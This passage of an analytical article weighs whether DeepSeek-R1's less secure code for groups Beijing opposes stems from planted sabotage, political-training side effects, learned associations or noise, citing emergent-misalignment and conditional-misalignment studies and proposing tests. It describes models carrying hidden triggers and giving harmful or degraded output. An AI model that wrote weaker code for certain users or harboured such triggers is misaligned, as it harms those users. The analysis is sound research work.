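| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −18% |

Qwen's result deserves a follow-up. China's content rules don't cover code for American agencies, so political training is not an obvious cause, and those agencies would be a far more useful target for a saboteur than a factory in Tibet. But these are again relative changes from a small sample. Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs because the models refused so often. That is an average of fewer than eight runs for each combination of the five models and 27 wordings, although some tests had up to 15. Booz Allen found no backdoors (deliberate hidden entrances), and Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* concludes that the evidence does not show intent.

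The 5% change for DeepSeek is very small, so it doesn't confirm CrowdStrike's result. It doesn't refute that result either, because the model and the wording were different.

### Emergent misalignment

CrowdStrike's preferred explanation is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training unexpectedly makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. On this account, DeepSeek trained R1 to follow the Party's line, and the model came to associate names such as Falun Gong with something bad. Seeing such a name would then make the model behave badly in general, which in a coding task means writing worse code.

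The original experiment ran in the reverse direction, from insecure code to harmful answers on other subjects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. For example, it suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. GPT-4o without this training gave no harmful answers to these questions. Nor did the harmful answers appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues suspect that the intent implied by the examples matters more than the code.

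In that experiment, training a model on insecure code led it to express harmful opinions. CrowdStrike's explanation requires the reverse, with training on political opinions leading to insecure code, and only for certain customers. Later research supports parts of this explanation.

The experiment closest to compliance training is in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026). The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 200 answers about economics that leaned right or left but were defensible and politely written. Its answers on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste shifted in the same direction. A developer who teaches a model approved answers about Taiwan could likewise unintentionally change the opinions it expresses on other subjects. However, accuracy on a mathematics test stayed within one percentage point of the original, so the slant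 did not spread to this technical skill. Graham and colleagues did not measure code security.

The restriction to certain customers is easier to explain. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then tried to correct it with 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model passed the standard evaluation but still gave misaligned answers to two of the eight questions when its hidden instructions resembled the original coding examples. The team repeated the two-stage training with DeepSeek-V3.1. Behaviour that looks like a response to a planted trigger can therefore be left over from earlier training. In R1's case, the name Falun Gong might bring back behaviour learned from the political examples.

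Models differ in how easily this happens. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), only two of 12 open-weight models consistently became misaligned, and DeepSeek-V3.1 was one of them. Stopping training earlier often avoided the problem.

The mechanism is still in dispute. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces it to a pattern of internal activity that the model already has before the extra training. Blocking this pattern during training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model without that training produced up to 45.4%. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that measured rates depend on the judge and the threshold, and that common tests can mistake lost ability for misalignment. The warning applies to one of CrowdStrike's examples. When asked for PHP code to process PayPal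 payments for a financial institution in Tibet, R1 produced code that was not valid PHP, which could reflect either misalignment or lost ability.

### Four explanations

The facts allow at least four explanations. Someone may have planted the behaviour on purpose. It may be a side effect of training R1 to comply with content rules. R1 may have learned the association from ordinary text, since there is much more good code by and for Americans than for Tibetans. Or there may be no political effect, only chance, errors in judging the code, and R1's usual sensitivity to irrelevant words in a prompt.

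The matrix below gives a rough probability of each item of evidence under each explanation. All the numbers are invented, and another analyst could reasonably choose others.

| Evidence | Sabotage | Compliance side effect | Learned association | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest rise in flaws for sensitive wordings | 50% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Crude, visible faults | 30% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Refusals and talk of policies in the reasoning | 40% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
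| Stronger effect in a smaller derived model | 30% | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| Better code for a football fan site | 70% | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Worst code for the Islamic State, best for Americans | 20% | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Failed replication | 50% | 50% | 50% | 90% |

The rise in flaws is small for a deliberate attack. The model that Betley and colleagues trained to write insecure code did so more than 80% of the time, while R1's rate reached 27.2%. A careful saboteur might keep the rate low to avoid notice, but the sabotage would then usually fail.

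The faults that CrowdStrike describes are easy to see. In the PayPal example, R1 put secret values directly into the code but wrote that the code followed "PayPal's best practices". In another example, it built a website for a Uyghur group with an administration page that anyone could open. These obvious faults are evidence against sabotage, because a saboteur would want flaws that survive a review. The evidence is not very strong, because CrowdStrike probably chose its clearest examples, and a saboteur could easily deny that a crude mistake was deliberate.

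The R1 reasoning that CrowdStrike quotes mentions policies but no plan to weaken the code. This is only weak evidence against sabotage, because a habit built into the weights need not appear in the written reasoning. The refusals are stronger evidence against it. A group that R1 refuses 45% of the time will probably use another model, and a saboteur would then lose the chance to put flaws in the group's software. The refusals do show that R1 had some political training, which earlier audits had already established.

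CrowdStrike found that a smaller model, which DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, often had even stronger biases. A planted trigger would have reached the smaller model only if R1's answers contained enough examples of it. An association from DeepSeek's pre-training text would also have had to pass through those answers, unless Meta's pre-training text contained it too. A general attitude might pass on more easily. Small models may also be more easily distracted by irrelevant words.

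The football comparison adds little. The fan site's flaws were much milder than those in the Uyghur group's site, but all three political explanations predict this difference. The Uyghur request also contained several triggers at once, and CrowdStrike doesn't say how many times it ran either request or whether the two were otherwise equally difficult. The same team had already reported worse code for sensitive groups, so another comparison of the same kind should not count as a new finding.

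Sabotage is a poor explanation for which customers got the best and worst code. Tom's Hardware reports that R1 wrote its most secure code for American projects. A Chinese saboteur would have more to gain from weak code in American companies than in the Islamic State, though Beijing opposes both militants and separatists.

### From the matrix to a conclusion

Multiplying the values in each column gives the combined likelihood of the evidence under each explanation. The evidence is about 10 times as likely under a compliance side effect as under sabotage, 6 times as likely under a learned association, and 2.6 times as likely under noise. The next table applies these ratios to the different starting beliefs of three analysts.

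| Starting beliefs | Sabotage | Compliance side effect | Learned association | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% sabotage, 30% each for the others | 2% | 52% | 32% | 14% |
| 50% sabotage, about 17% each for the others | 14% | 45% | 28% | 12% |
| 70% noise, 10% each for the others | 3% | 28% | 17% | 52% |

None of the analysts ends up with sabotage as the leading explanation, not even the one who initially thought it as likely as not. The ranking of the other three explanations depends on the analyst's initial beliefs. The table therefore gives little support to CrowdStrike's choice of emergent misalignment over a learned association, or even over noise.

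The calculation assumes that the rows are independent, which is only roughly true. The case against sabotage also relies on two of them, the crude faults and the choice of victims. If an analyst decides that a clever saboteur would fake incompetence and gladly harm the Islamic State, the evidence in both rows becomes as likely under sabotage as under compliance. The chance of sabotage then rises to 7%, 40% and 11% for the three analysts. Someone who starts out suspicious can therefore remain suspicious, but mostly because of that starting belief, since no row in the matrix favours sabotage over a compliance side effect.

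An analyst might write the finding like this:

It is very unlikely that anyone deliberately trained DeepSeek-R1 to write insecure code for groups that Beijing opposes. A side effect of political training, an association learned from ordinary text, and noise all remain plausible explanations. Confidence in this judgement is low because the main evidence comes from one company's test, whose full results are not public, and the one known attempt to repeat it failed but was too small to settle the matter. The judgement also assumes that a saboteur would prefer subtle flaws and would not have the model refuse to help the targeted groups.

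### Experiments that would change the finding

The easiest step would be for CrowdStrike to publish R1's 30,250 answers and their scores, along with the corresponding results for the Western models. Anyone could then compare the results for different prompt wordings on each task and see whether the effect is limited to R1.

A new test should choose closely matched comparisons in advance, pairing Tibet with Nepal, Uyghurs with Kurds, and Falun Gong with a religious movement that China does not object to. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 22.8% to 27.2%, it would need about 1,500 answers for each wording, six times as many as CrowdStrike used. It should check the programs with scanning software or actual attempts to break into them, instead of using an AI judge. If the effect disappears, noise would be the best explanation for CrowdStrike's result, not sabotage.

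If the effect survives, versions of R1 with fewer political restrictions, such as Perplexity's R1-1776, could help find its source. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models*, such versions largely keep R1's other abilities. If one of them writes equally secure code for everyone, the political training was probably responsible. If the gap remains, a learned association or a separate trigger becomes more likely. Testing DeepSeek's base model would then help distinguish the two, because an association learned in pre-training should already be present there.

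Researchers could also test CrowdStrike's theory by training a clean model on a few hundred approved, code-free answers about Falun Gong and Tibet, and measuring the security of its programs before and after. As a control, they would train a second copy of the model on a matched set of neutral answers on the same subjects. If insecure code appeared only after training on the approved answers, the result would show that compliance training alone can produce the pattern.

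Evidence for sabotage would instead show one kind of reliably exploitable flaw recurring across unrelated tasks. The flaw would appear at a high rate in code for the organisations that Chinese intelligence most wants to break into, and R1 would rarely refuse their requests. Training examples that paired the names of such organisations with flawed code would be even stronger evidence, and would outweigh everything in the matrix.
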